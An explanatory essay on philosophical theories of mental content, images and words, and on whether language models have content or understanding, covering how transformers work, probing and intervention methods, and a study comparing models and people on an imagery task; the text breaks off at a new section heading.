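# Mental content, words and images: theories of intentionality and whether language models understand

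## Content, words and images: the distinctions, and how a language model works

In the philosophy of mind, intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief, hope, memory or fear is about some thing or situation and represents it as being a certain way. Its content is what it represents as being so, which can be true or false or, for a perception, accurate or inaccurate. Philosophers who work on intentionality ask how anything, such as a brain state, a sentence or a painting, comes to be about something else. Aristotle and the medieval logicians had answers, but the modern discussion dates from a book Franz Brentano published in 1874.

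Large language models are computer systems that learn mostly from written text and can converse on almost any topic. Among people, fluent and relevant speech is good evidence of thought. How good that evidence is for a machine that learned from words depends in part on the older question of whether the content of a thought is distinct from the words that express it and from any picture that comes to mind with it.

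### One belief and its parts

Suppose a driver, Marta, believes that the bridge into town is closed. She might tell her passenger, "The bridge is closed," or tell a French friend on the phone, "Le pont est fermé." She might picture a barrier across the road. Or she might turn off a mile before the river while talking about something else, with no sentence about the bridge or picture of it in her mind. On the everyday view, she believes the same thing in all four cases. Philosophers have disagreed most about the last one.

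Marta's belief is about the bridge, which is its *object*. The *content* of her belief is that the bridge is closed. Believing is her *attitude* to that content, and other people can have different attitudes to it. Her passenger doubts that the bridge is closed, and the ferry owner hopes that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* entry describes a theory on which believing, fearing and regretting that Elvis Presley is dead are different relations to the same mental representation.

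A *vehicle* is any physical or mental item that carries a content. Marta's English sentence is one vehicle, her French sentence is another, and the picture in her mind is a third. If she has the belief while chatting about something else, the vehicle is presumably some state of her brain. Vehicles also differ in *format*, the way they are built. Mental states are traditionally divided into those that represent somewhat as sentences do and those that represent somewhat as drawings, maps and photographs do. A picture of a closed bridge has to show it from some angle, with a barrier of some shape, while a sentence saying that the bridge is closed need not specify either.

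"Intentionality" is easily confused with "intention" and "intensionality". An intention to act, such as Marta's intention to turn left, is only one of the many kinds of state that are about something. Intensionality, with an *s*, is a logical feature of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry illustrates it with "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which are true of exactly the same animals but differ in meaning. The words share the Latin root *tendere*, and the image behind "intentionality" is of a mind aimed at a target, as an archer aims a bow.

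### Content and object: Brentano and Twardowski

Brentano wanted a criterion that would separate psychology from physics. He found it in what he called intentional inexistence: "Every mental phenomenon includes something as object within itself." In presentation (his word for simply having something before the mind) something is presented, in judgment something is affirmed or denied, and in love something is loved. He added that no physical phenomenon is like this. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the example of an iceberg, which is not about anything, although a belief can be about it.

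In *Brentano on intentionality*, the philosopher Tim Crane argues that by "inexistence" Brentano meant that the object exists *in* the mental act. In 1874 Brentano did not distinguish between the object of an act and its content. Crane rejects the common reading of "inexistence" as non-existence, which would make Brentano's topic thoughts about things that don't exist, such as unicorns.

That left him with a puzzle. Many nineteenth-century physicists held that light travels through a substance they called the aether. Someone who judges that there is no aether is correct. But if the object of the judgment is an item in the judge's own mind, the judgment is false, because that item exists. If the object is a substance filling space outside the mind, there seems to be nothing for the judge to reject.

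Kazimierz Twardowski, a student of Brentano's, responded in 1894 by distinguishing content from object. The object is what a person presents to herself, and the content is that through which she presents it. Someone who denies that the aether exists has a real content in mind and, through it, rejects an object that does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski* entry describes his best-known comparison, which uses the phrase "painted landscape". The phrase can mean a stretch of country that somebody painted, or it can mean the painting itself, which is not a landscape. "Presented object" is ambiguous in the same way, and Twardowski thought this had led people to confuse content with object.

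He also had an argument that does not rely on nonexistent objects. The Roman town of Juvavum and the birthplace of Mozart are the same place, Salzburg, but someone can think of it as a Roman town without thinking of Mozart. So two presentations can have the same object but different content.

Twardowski went further and held that every presentation has an object, even the presentation of a round square, though some of these objects do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no non-circular argument for this claim, which will persuade only those who already accept that every name, including "round square", names something. Brentano came to a more economical view. In 1911 he wrote that when someone thinks of something, the thinker must exist but "the object of his thinking need not exist at all", and that thinking is therefore only "quasi-relational", meaning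 that it resembles a relation but is not quite one.

The distinction between content and object still has critics. In *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, Bourget and Mendelovici leave it out of their definitions because, they argue, it isn't obvious before any theorizing that thoughts have two components of different natures. They define content neutrally as whatever a mental state represents, which might turn out to be an ordinary thing, an abstract entity or a feature of the mind. The paper is a dialogue, and one speaker defends the view that the content of a thought about a pop star is, at least in part, the pop star himself. The reply is that the thought that Santa Claus is jolly differs from the thought that Pegasus is jolly, and a difference between existing objects can't explain this because neither Santa Claus nor Pegasus exists.

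The same goes for Marta if her map is wrong and the council never built the bridge. She would still believe something, and would still take the long way round because of it. Some philosophers disagree. They hold that a thought about a particular thing could not exist without that thing, so Marta would at most seem to herself to be thinking of a particular bridge. The dispute is about how much of a thought's content depends on things outside the head. Both sides can still call the bridge the "object" and what she takes to be true of it the "content".

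### Sense and reference

Gottlob Frege, the German logician, drew a similar distinction in 1892 by examining language. The morning star and the evening star, which the Greeks called Phosphorus and Hesperus, are both the planet Venus. A person who does not know this can rationally believe that Hesperus is shining and deny that Phosphorus is. If the content of her belief were determined entirely by its object and the property it ascribes to that object, she would be believing and denying the same thing.

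Frege concluded that an expression has both a *reference*, the thing it stands for, and a *sense*, the mode of presentation of that thing. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have the same reference but different senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry treats senses as something like descriptions, such as "the star that appears in the evening" for "Hesperus" and "the star that appears in the morning" for "Phosphorus". The difference in sense also explains why someone can learn something from being told that Hesperus is Phosphorus, but not from being told that Hesperus is Hesperus.

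Frege's case suggests a test: two claims differ in content, at least on a fine-grained way of counting, if a rational person can accept one while rejecting the other. Marta may believe that the Old Bridge is closed but plan a route over it, believing that the crossing is open, because she doesn't recognise it by the road number on her satnav. On a coarser way of counting, based only on the object and the property, her two beliefs contradict each other. Neither way of counting is wrong, but a claim that two people or two sentences "have the same content" means little until it is clear which one is being used.

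Twardowski took the meaning of a name to be a mental content that belongs to the individual speaker. Frege, by contrast, held that a thought is objective and that many people can grasp the same one. He distinguished thoughts from the private ideas in each person's mind. When Marta and her French friend agree about the bridge, they have two similar contents on Twardowski's account but share a single thought on Frege's.

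### Two questions about separability

Asking whether content is "separable" from words or images raises two different questions, and switching between them causes much confusion.

One question, about *variation*, is whether the same content can go with different words or images, and whether the same words or image can go with different contents. Marta's two sentences suggest that one content can go with different words. The same words can also have different contents. "The bridge is closed" has one content when said at one river on Monday and another when said at a different river on Tuesday. Twardowski emphasized such sentences in a 1900 paper. He noted that "My father is called Vincent" may be true when one person says it and false when another does, and inferred that truth belongs to the judgment, which the sentence only expresses outwardly and often incompletely. An image can also go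 with different contents. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that a picture of a man walking up a hill would serve equally well as a picture of a man walking backwards down it, but thinking that he is climbing is different from thinking that he is descending.

The other is a question about *independence*. Can anyone have a content with no words at all, or with no images at all?

Even if the same thought can be expressed in different words or images, it does not follow that it can occur without any. A printer can set the same novel in any of a hundred typefaces but has to use some typeface. Perhaps thought is similar, and the belief about the bridge can take English, French or pictorial form but must take some such form. The case of Marta turning off the road in mid-conversation is meant to count against this. It does so only if she has the belief at that moment, rather than merely acting from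 habit, and only if no unnoticed inner sentence is guiding her.

### Original and derived intentionality

The council puts up a sign that reads BRIDGE CLOSED. The sign is about the bridge, but only because people wrote it, and others read it, as English. If paint had dripped from a passing lorry in the same shapes, it would not be about anything. Philosophers call this *derived* intentionality. Bourget and Mendelovici define intentionality as derived when it is constituted by, or depends on, other instances of intentionality, and as *original* when it depends on no others. Words, signposts and pictures are the standard examples of derived intentionality, and thoughts are the standard examples of original intentionality. Bourget and Mendelovici add that it is an open question whether the derived cases are intentionality at all.

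Daniel Dennett argued that human intentionality is itself derived, because natural selection designed brains much as engineers design robots. If a robot's states get their meaning from its makers, he reasoned, ours get theirs from evolution. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that, for the contents of thoughts, his discussion shows neither that humans lack original intentionality nor that the distinction between original and derived intentionality collapses.

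When a language model prints "The bridge is closed", the sentence has derived meaning, because English speakers will read it as English. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* uses the name bibliotechnism for the view that the sentence has only derived meaning. On this view, the model is a cultural technology like a photocopier or a printing press, and even a sentence that nobody has written before inherits its meaning from the human text used in training. The same paper raises a difficulty: models sometimes coin a new name for a new thing, and there is then no earlier use of the name from which to inherit a reference. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, report an opposing argument by Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo that the representations inside language models have content of their own, independent of outside interpreters and social conventions.

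The printed sentence and the model's internal states are different vehicles of content, so a conclusion about the content of one may not apply to the other. Neither conclusion settles whether the model understands anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. Similarly, psychologists say that the early stages of the human visual system represent edges and contrasts, without supposing that those stages understand what an edge is.

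Understanding requires more than content, although philosophers disagree about what else it requires. It may be the ability to draw the right conclusions and apply a claim to new cases, or perhaps something further. John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, addresses this issue. Whether a system is conscious is a third question. A state is conscious, in the relevant sense, if there is something it is like to be in it. The questions about content, understanding and consciousness are distinct, but their answers may be related. Some philosophers hold that original intentionality is a form of consciousness, a claim that needs an argument. If they are right, a system without experience has no original content either.

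### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, which is a large set of simple computing units arranged in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection between them. Training adjusts these weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives a compact account of the process.

Software first cuts the model's input text into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. At the start, the vector for "bridge" is the same whether the text is about rivers, dentistry or cards. Each layer of the network then revises the vector. In the transformer, now the dominant design, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, in proportion to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it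 was easy", attention lets the vector for "it" pick up information from "class". The vector computed for a given token at a given layer is called an *activation*, so a text of 20 tokens yields 1,200 activations in a model with 60 layers.

From the activations at the last layer the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

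During training, the right answer is the token that comes next in the text. The usual penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is about 0.7 if the probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. An algorithm then slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over trillions of words. To write, the model picks a probable next token, adds it to the text, and runs again.

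The resulting model continues text well but often answers questions poorly, so developers train it further, first on sample conversations and then on feedback. People rank alternative answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also use automated feedback, such as from a program that checks whether code runs or a sum is correct.

The claim that a language model "only predicts the next word" does not establish that it cannot have states about bridges. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. Later training optimises the model for things other than prediction, and in any case a learning objective does not fully describe what the trained system does. This rebuts only the short argument against content, and we still have to find out what happens inside the model.

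Many of the philosophical arguments about language models concern *text-only* models, which learn only from text. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, is an example. *Multimodal* models also learn from images, sound or other data. Often, a second network converts patches of an image into vectors, which the model processes alongside the vectors for the text. The leading models of 2026 are multimodal. They also use tools, so they can run a search or a program and continue from the result. A model that has just fetched the highway authority's page is related to Marta's bridge differently from one that has only old text. An argument that assumes a model was trained on text alone therefore applies only to some systems.

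### Probes and interventions

Researchers can record every activation in a model, which is more than anyone can do with a brain. The difficulty is in reading them.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. To test whether a model registers that a bridge is closed, a researcher could collect a thousand short passages, half implying that a bridge is closed and half that it is open, and record one activation, *h*, for each. She would then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for the closed bridges and negative for the open ones. If the probe also sorts passages that were not in its training data, the activations carry information that separates the two groups. That information depends on the choice of passages. If all the closed-bridge passages contain the word "closed", the probe may have detected only that word,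 so a careful design also includes passages that imply the closure without using it, such as "Traffic has to go round by the ferry."

Even a well-designed probe shows only a correlation. The activation may carry information that the rest of the network does not use, just as the colour of a letter's ink carries information about the pen without affecting what the reader does. The probe's success does not show that any part of the model uses the activation in the same way.

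An *intervention* tests whether a model uses the information a probe finds, by changing an activation during a run and observing the output. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. A probe can find grammatical number in the activations. When researchers erased that information, models got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is strong evidence that they had been using it.

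In another method, *activation patching*, the researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another. She could run the model on two matching stories, one in which the bridge is closed and one in which it is open, then copy a single activation from the closed-bridge run into the open-bridge run. If the model now sends the driver by the ferry, that activation affects the route. She would also need a control, such as copying an activation from an unrelated story, because a large enough disturbance will change almost any output.

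A successful intervention shows that the model uses a state, but it does not by itself show that the state *represents* the closed bridge. Sprevak and Fallon report that John Krakauer and William Ramsey object to similar claims in neuroscience because treating a brain state as merely a causal link between stimulus and response often explains the data just as well as giving it content. Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence, which should depend, for example, on how later and higher-level operations use the state.

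## Whether a thought's content is separate from mental images

A mental image is a picture-like or sensation-like state that a person has without perceiving the thing pictured. Someone who hears the word "bridge" may have a mental image of one, and this may seem to be how she understands the word. On the image theory of thought, Marta can think about the bridge because she has an image of it, and her thought is about a bridge rather than a tower because the image resembles a bridge. If the theory is right, nobody could have the thought without some image.

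### Ideas as copies of impressions

David Hume gave the classic statement of the theory in *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the first section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He divided everything present to the mind into *impressions*, which are sensations, passions and emotions as they first appear, and *ideas*, "the faint images of these in thinking and reasoning". He wrote that the red we imagine in the dark and the red we see in sunshine differ in degree but not in nature.

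Ideas do not always copy impressions exactly. Hume had seen Paris but could not call up all its streets in their true proportions, and he could imagine a New Jerusalem with golden pavements and ruby walls, which he had never seen. He therefore restricted the rule to simple ideas, such as those of one colour or one taste. He held that each simple idea derives from a simple impression that it exactly represents, and that complex ideas are made up of simple ones. His main evidence was that simple impressions come before the matching ideas. We give a child the idea of scarlet by showing her something scarlet, and nobody tries to produce the sensation from the idea. He allowed one exception. A man who has seen every shade of blue except one could probably supply the missing shade in imagination, but Hume thought the case too unusual to overturn the rule.

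Hume held that the materials of thought come from perception and that an idea represents a thing by resembling it. One can accept either claim and reject the other. Most of the famous objections are to the second claim, which is about content.

### The general triangle

Any triangle a person pictures has particular angles, but a person can also think about triangles in general. John Locke wrote that it takes some "pains and skill" to form the general idea of a triangle, because the triangle must have equal sides and unequal sides, a right angle and no right angle, "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), asked readers to look for such an idea in their own minds, confident that they would not find one. Scholars still dispute whether Locke meant a mental picture, and some read his abstract ideas as closer to descriptions.

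Berkeley's own solution begins with a geometer who draws a black line, an inch long, to show how to cut a line in two. The drawing shows one line, but the proof holds for all lines because it doesn't use the colour or the length. Similarly, someone can prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles while picturing a triangle with a right angle and two equal sides. The result holds for every triangle because the proof doesn't depend on the right angle or the equal sides. So the thought is general because of how the geometer uses the picture.

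Hume agreed, and tried to explain how the use works. Hearing the word "triangle" revives the idea of one triangle together with a "custom", a readiness to call up others when they matter. Until then, the others are in the mind "only in power", as Hume put it. If someone pictures an equilateral triangle and asserts that the three angles of any triangle are equal, triangles of other shapes come to mind and she sees that she is wrong. Hume also noticed that an image of one small equilateral triangle could serve for thinking about figures, figures with straight sides, regular figures, triangles or equilateral triangles. These five thoughts share an image but differ in content because different habits go with the five terms, and the habits are not themselves images. So even the image theory's best-known defender relied on something besides images to give a general thought its content.

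Berkeley accepted that people can use words for long stretches without forming mental images. He wrote that in reading and conversation, people mostly use names as they use letters in algebra, where each letter stands for a quantity but nobody has to think of that quantity at every step.

### What an image leaves open

Frege objected that images are private. He observed that the name Bucephalus, which belonged to Alexander the Great's horse, will probably call up different images in a painter, a horseman and a zoologist, though all of them understand it. In his 1892 essay on sense and reference, he compared this to observing the Moon through a telescope. The Moon corresponds to the reference of a name. The optical image inside the telescope corresponds to the sense, because it shows the Moon from only one position but several people can use it. The image on each observer's retina corresponds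 to the idea, which nobody else can have. So on Frege's view, the single thought that Marta shares with her French friend cannot be a private picture.

A supporter of the image theory could reply that two people may have separate images of the same kind, as two households may own prints of one photograph. This reply works for people who picture the same thing, but not for the painter and the zoologist, who picture different things and still understand the same name.

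Wittgenstein's picture of the man on the hill, which fits a climb and a descent equally well, is part of a longer argument in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Suppose someone hears the word "cube", imagines a drawing of a cube, and then points to a triangular prism and calls it a cube. Her use of the word doesn't seem to fit the picture. Wittgenstein answered that we can easily imagine a method of projection (a rule for getting from a solid to its drawing) that makes the picture fit the prism. He thought the picture had seemed to force one use on us only because no other use had occurred to us.

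Imagining the method of projection as well, say as a sketch of two cubes with lines joining their corners, does not solve the problem, because the sketch is another picture that someone could apply in different ways. Wittgenstein distinguished the picture that comes before a person's mind from the application she makes of it over time, and pointed out that the two can conflict. The argument is the same whether the picture is in her imagination or on paper. He thought people usually apply the drawing of a cube in much the same way as one another, which gives us a normal case to compare unusual ones against. A Martian might describe the man on the hill as sliding down, but Wittgenstein felt no need to explain why we do not.

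An image can also match a thing perfectly without being about it. Hilary Putnam, in the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), described an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a drawing of Winston Churchill. The trail does not depict Churchill, even if a passer-by might see it as a picture of him. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, reconstructs how Putnam extended this point to mental images. In Putnam's example, an inhabitant of a distant planet without trees finds a sheet of paper on which spilt paint has dried into what looks exactly like a picture of a tree. Afterwards he has a mental image just like the one a person on Earth has when she pictures a tree. Putnam concludes that his image represents the strange object on the paper, whatever that may be, and not a tree.

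Putnam then added words. A person could memorise a Japanese speech from the radio and run it through her head, perhaps with a feeling of understanding that a hypnotist has induced, and refer to nothing by it. He concluded that everything in someone's consciousness could be as it is in a person who is thinking about trees, although she is not thinking about trees. What she lacks is causal contact with them. (He went on to apply the argument to a conversing machine, a case that bears on whether meaning can be learned from text alone.)

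Ludwig objects that the argument rests on a false picture of the mind. If Putnam is right, nothing a person can find by introspection settles what she is thinking. Ludwig holds that introspection is the only basis she could have for knowing this, so she would not know the contents of her own thoughts. He does not infer that reference is independent of causes, only that this argument against it fails. One might also doubt that the consciousness of someone thinking about trees consists only of images, words and a feeling of understanding. But neither reply helps the image theory, since the tree picture still counts against the claim that an image is about whatever it resembles. Nelson Goodman made the related point that resemblance runs in both directions. Churchill resembles his portrait as much as it resembles him, but he does not represent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists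 this among the arguments that turned philosophers away from image theories.

The encyclopedia also credits Frege and Peter Geach with the objection that images cannot express logical concepts. Negation is the clearest example. If Marta thinks that there is no boat under the bridge, she could picture empty water, but that image would equally show the absence of a swan or a swimmer. She could picture a boat with a cross through it, but she would have to interpret the cross as "not", and on a map a cross might mean "here". "Or" and "if" are no easier to picture. Two pictures side by side might show alternatives, stages of a story, or two things that are both true.

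Berkeley's triangle, Wittgenstein's cube and the crossed-out boat all raise the difficulty that an image fits more than one content, so something besides the image must fix how the thinker applies it. If that is a further image, it too fits more than one application. At some point the content must depend on something other than an image, such as a habit, a shared practice or a causal connection. Hume came close to saying this when he wrote that an idea's reference to an object is something "of which in itself it bears no mark or character".

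Words raise the same difficulty as pictures. Wittgenstein observed that the right algebraic formula may occur to a pupil who still does not understand how to continue the series, so replacing images with sentences would not by itself solve the problem. The argument is that thoughts with different contents can involve the same image, and this is compatible with images being necessary for thought, even if they do not determine what a thought is about.

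### Concepts built from perception

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, in *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999), and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), revived the image theory in a form meant to survive these objections. On Barsalou's account, a person who looks at a bridge attends to parts of the experience, such as the span or the noise of the traffic, and her brain stores traces of the activity in the areas that process sight and sound. Later bridges add more traces. Thinking of a bridge consists of reactivating some of these traces, which partially re-runs the experience of seeing or crossing one. The traces need not be conscious, and they can be sketchy, preserving the span but leaving out the colour, so the theory doesn't require anyone to form Locke's impossible triangle.

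Barsalou treated negation as a failure to match. Someone who thinks that there is no balloon above a cloud simulates a balloon in that position, compares the simulation with the scene and registers that they differ. But the negation then lies in the comparison, which is an operation on images rather than another image. Prinz rejected resemblance as the source of content. He held that a perceptual trace is about bridges because bridges reliably activate it and because a bridge helped to produce it. By that standard, the image on Putnam's treeless planet is not about trees.

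The theory keeps Hume's claim about where ideas come from, and it also holds that the vehicles of thought are entirely perceptual. Diane Pecher, René Zeelenberg and Barsalou reported evidence for this second claim in 2003. People were slower to confirm that a blender can be loud if they had just confirmed that cranberries are tart than if they had just confirmed that leaves rustle, as though they had to switch from one sense to another to answer. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza have replied to such findings that the sensory activity could be a by-product of thinking, much as a person's mouth may water when she thinks of a lemon even though the watering is not part of her concept.

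Even if Barsalou and Prinz are right about the format of thought, it does not follow that a given thought needs a particular image. Two people could think of the same bridge using different perceptual traces, one of its outline and the other of the sound it makes under a lorry. On Barsalou and Prinz's theory, though, nobody can think of the bridge without any perceptual traces.

### Imageless thought

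Psychologists working with Oswald Külpe at Würzburg were the first to try to settle by experiment whether a thought's content is independent of mental images. They collected reports of thinking in the first decade of the twentieth century. Karl Marbe had people lift two weights and judge which was heavier. They could describe sensations and an occasional image, but found nothing in them that made the experience a judgement. Karl Bühler gave trained observers difficult questions and aphorisms. They answered whether they agreed or understood, then described what had gone through their minds. They often reported knowing what was meant without having had any picture or words in mind.

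Edward Titchener, at Cornell University, did not believe the Würzburg observers' reports of thinking without images. He thought that they had overlooked faint images and bodily sensations, or had described what they were thinking about instead of the experience of thinking about it. His own thinking was full of images, and he wrote that the notion of meaning came to him as the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into some dark, soft material. Nothing in the look of a scoop makes it stand for meaning, and Titchener accepted that an image needs a context to mean anything. But he took that context to consist of further images and sensations, and Wittgenstein later argued that adding more of these does not explain how an image gets its meaning.

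Trained observers in one laboratory found imageless thoughts while those in another found images, and there was no independent way to check either side's reports. In 1913, John Watson used the dispute as a reason for psychology to give up introspection altogether. The Würzburg reports do show that people can think without *noticing* an image. They don't show whether an unnoticed image was present, a question that researchers on both sides took up again a century later with better methods.

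### The imagery debate

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found a way to study mental images by timing people. They showed eight people pairs of drawings of solid shapes made of cubes and asked whether the two shapes were the same or mirror images. When the shapes were the same, the time people took to answer rose almost linearly with the angle between them, from about one second when they were aligned to over four seconds when one was upside down relative to the other. People seemed to be turning one of the shapes in their minds at about 60 degrees a second.

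Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images are picture-like in format. In one of his experiments, people memorised a map of an imaginary island, then pictured it and shifted their attention from one landmark to another. The further apart the landmarks were on the map, the longer this took, as it would if the image itself were laid out in something like space. Zenon Pylyshyn replied that people asked to imagine scanning a map know that longer distances take longer to cross, and reproduce the delay without meaning to. When he asked people for the compass direction from one remembered place to another, distance made no difference to how long they took. He held that the underlying representation is *propositional*, meaning that it is more like a set of sentences describing the scene.

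Timing data alone could not decide between picture-like and sentence-like accounts of mental imagery. John Anderson argued in 1978 that for any account with picture-like representations, there is one with sentence-like representations that predicts the same times, as long as theorists can choose the processes that operate on them. To many, brain scans seemed to favor the picture-like accounts, because imagining a scene can activate parts of the visual cortex that are laid out like a map of the visual field. According to *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025), the current consensus is that most people's visual imagery relies mainly on pictorial representations.

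Kosslyn and Pylyshyn disagreed about the vehicles of thought (the mental states that carry content) and hardly at all about content. Both would have said that Marta can represent the barrier as standing to the left of the toll booth, but they differed on whether the state that represents this is laid out like a picture. Even if the pictorial side is right that people use picture-like states to think about shapes and layouts, it doesn't follow that they need such states to think that the toll is unfair.

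### Aphantasia

Between 1 and 4% of people report no conscious mental imagery, a condition called aphantasia. These people can plainly think of absent things, so such thinking does not require conscious images. They also do almost as well as others on tasks designed to require imagery. McCarty and Morales cite a range of such findings. In a study of mental rotation, people with aphantasia were slower than others but more accurate. In a study that asked people to draw scenes from memory, those with aphantasia had trouble with the objects but not with their locations. Many of them say they do such tasks by putting things into words.

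A rival explanation is that people with aphantasia may have mental images and use them without being aware of them. Bence Nanay has defended the idea of unconscious mental imagery. In 2025, Matthias Michel, Jorge Morales, Ned Block and Hakwan Lau took this possibility seriously and compared aphantasia to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. Morales also co-wrote a paper that presents aphantasia as a reason to reconsider the propositional view.

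Reports of verbal strategies do not refute the proposal that people use unconscious images, because people are often poor judges of how they reach their answers. But the proposal changes the image theory considerably. Hume thought that anyone could confirm the theory by looking into his own mind, and introspection cannot detect an unconscious image. Evidence for such images has to come from the brain or from the pattern of a person's errors.

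It is also possible that "imagery" covers two abilities, imagining how objects look and imagining where things are in relation to one another. Some patients with brain damage have lost conscious imagery but can still reason about space. If people with aphantasia still have the spatial ability, that would explain the scene drawings and mean that mental rotation was never a good test of whether someone can picture things.

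### Language models on an imagery task

The task that McCarty and Morales gave to language models comes from a dispute about whether mental images can be ambiguous. In 1985 Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg briefly showed people the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit, then asked them to form a mental image of it and find the other animal in the image. Nobody could, but when the same people drew the figure from memory, they found the other animal in their own drawing. This suggested that a mental image comes with an interpretation that a drawing lacks. Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah answered in 1989 with examples in which people do discover something new in an image. In one, people imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left and attach a capital J to the bottom. Many then recognise an umbrella, which neither letter suggested.

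This task seemed solvable only with mental pictures, since the answer depends on how the combined shape looks. In a 2025 paper, McCarty and Morales used the 12 original items and wrote 48 new ones with two to four steps each. In one item, two lowercase o's are placed side by side and touching, with a third o on top and a v underneath, which makes an ice cream or a bunch of balloons. In one of the hardest, an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D form a computer mouse.

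A hundred people each heard 15 of the 60 items as audio recordings. They could replay the instructions but could not draw. The models received all 60 items as text. Another 376 people rated how well each answer described a picture of the intended shape, from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Completely"). These raters gave high marks to literal answers such as "bd" for a b joined to a d, so McCarty and Morales, who knew the intended answers, also graded every answer, and their marks make up half of each score.

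| Who answered | Mean score (1 to 5) | p-value against people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 3.65 | below .0001 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3.35 | .0004 |
| o3-Pro (OpenAI) | 3.31 | below .0001 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3.13 | .0067 |
| People | 2.85 | |
| o3, generating images | 2.77 | .673 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 2.66 | .441 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 2.65 | .590 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference between the model and people. McCarty and Morales made 18 such comparisons, so they divided the usual threshold of .05 by 18, which gives .0028. By that standard, GPT-5, o3-Pro and Gemini 3 Pro beat people and o3 did not, although McCarty and Morales count o3 among the models that did. The other commercial models did worse than people, as did all four models with openly available weights. The weakest, Qwen 3, averaged 1.58,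 and Qwen 3 VL, a related model that also takes images, averaged 1.99.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the high scores. Most of the items were new, and no model solved all 12 of the old ones, which might have been in its training data. The models also had to keep track of several shapes through turns and reflections to name the result. Their answers were less cautious than people's: people answered "I don't know" or something like it 54 times, and no model ever did.

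How much a model wrote before answering made a large difference. GPT-5 can be set to write more or less text as it works through a problem, and its mean fell from 3.35 at the highest setting to 2.97 at medium, 2.53 at low and 2.04 at minimal, though the drop from high to medium was not statistically significant. McCarty and Morales take this as a sign that the models solve the task by manipulating language. They may be right, since a model could write down where each stroke begins and ends and then reason about the list. But a model can also use its written steps as notes, while the people in the experiment had to hold everything in their heads, so the comparison is not quite even.

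Generating images did not help the models. When McCarty and Morales had o3 generate an image at each step and consult it, its mean score fell significantly, from 3.13 to 2.77, and the two other models they tested this way did not improve. Image generators often make mistakes when they have to combine shapes in a specified arrangement, so the result may show only that using a badly drawn image is worse than using no image.

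McCarty and Morales set out three explanations of the models' success. A model might reason from descriptions alone, using only information from text about how letters and umbrellas look. It might reason in a sentence-like format but use visual information from images in its training, such as what an umbrella icon looks like. Or it might form and transform something like a picture inside the network. They think this third explanation is the least likely, partly because image generation is so poor at this kind of combination, and they cite evidence that pictorial information disappears early in the part of a vision-language model that processes text.

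The scores don't fully support the study's summary that "language alone may be sufficient." The models that beat people had learned from images as well as text, and for such models all three explanations remain open. A text-only model that did well would best support the purely verbal explanation, but the study contains no such model. The gap between Qwen 3 and Qwen 3 VL was too small to be significant, so it does not show that training on images helps. The experiment does show that a high score on this task is weak evidence of mental images, in people as well as models.

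The human results support that conclusion better than the models' do. Each participant also filled in a standard questionnaire on how vivid their mental images are. Vividness did not significantly predict success (the correlation was −0.17). One of the hundred participants reported no imagery and came fifth. Of the seven with the most vivid imagery, three finished among the top 24 and four among the bottom 24. A single person with aphantasia proves little, and that person may have had unconscious images or good spatial imagination. The models' results are also weak evidence, since other researchers have found that text-only models can acquire some spatial concepts, and a representation of where the strokes are might be enough to find the umbrella.

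To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to examine a model's activations while it does the task. She could train a probe to detect whether the J is below or above the D, then alter the activations that encode this and see whether the model still answers "umbrella". But the owners of the models that solved the task don't give access to their activations, so she could only run this test on models that failed.

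## Whether a thought's content is separate from words

Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who has the right formula in mind but cannot continue the series shows that someone can have words without understanding them. It is harder to say whether anyone can have a thought without words, partly because "without words" can mean three things.

The *wording claim* is that a thought's content does not depend on any particular wording, so Marta can have the same belief, that the bridge is closed, whether she puts it in English or French. The *language claim* is that content does not depend on any public language, so someone who had never learned a spoken or signed language could have the same belief. The *format claim* is that content does not depend on any sentence-like representation, even a private one in the brain, so a map-like state might carry it instead. Each claim is stronger than the one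 before. Almost everyone accepts the wording claim. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who did most to defend the language claim, largely rejected the format claim.

### Translation, ambiguity and "I am here"

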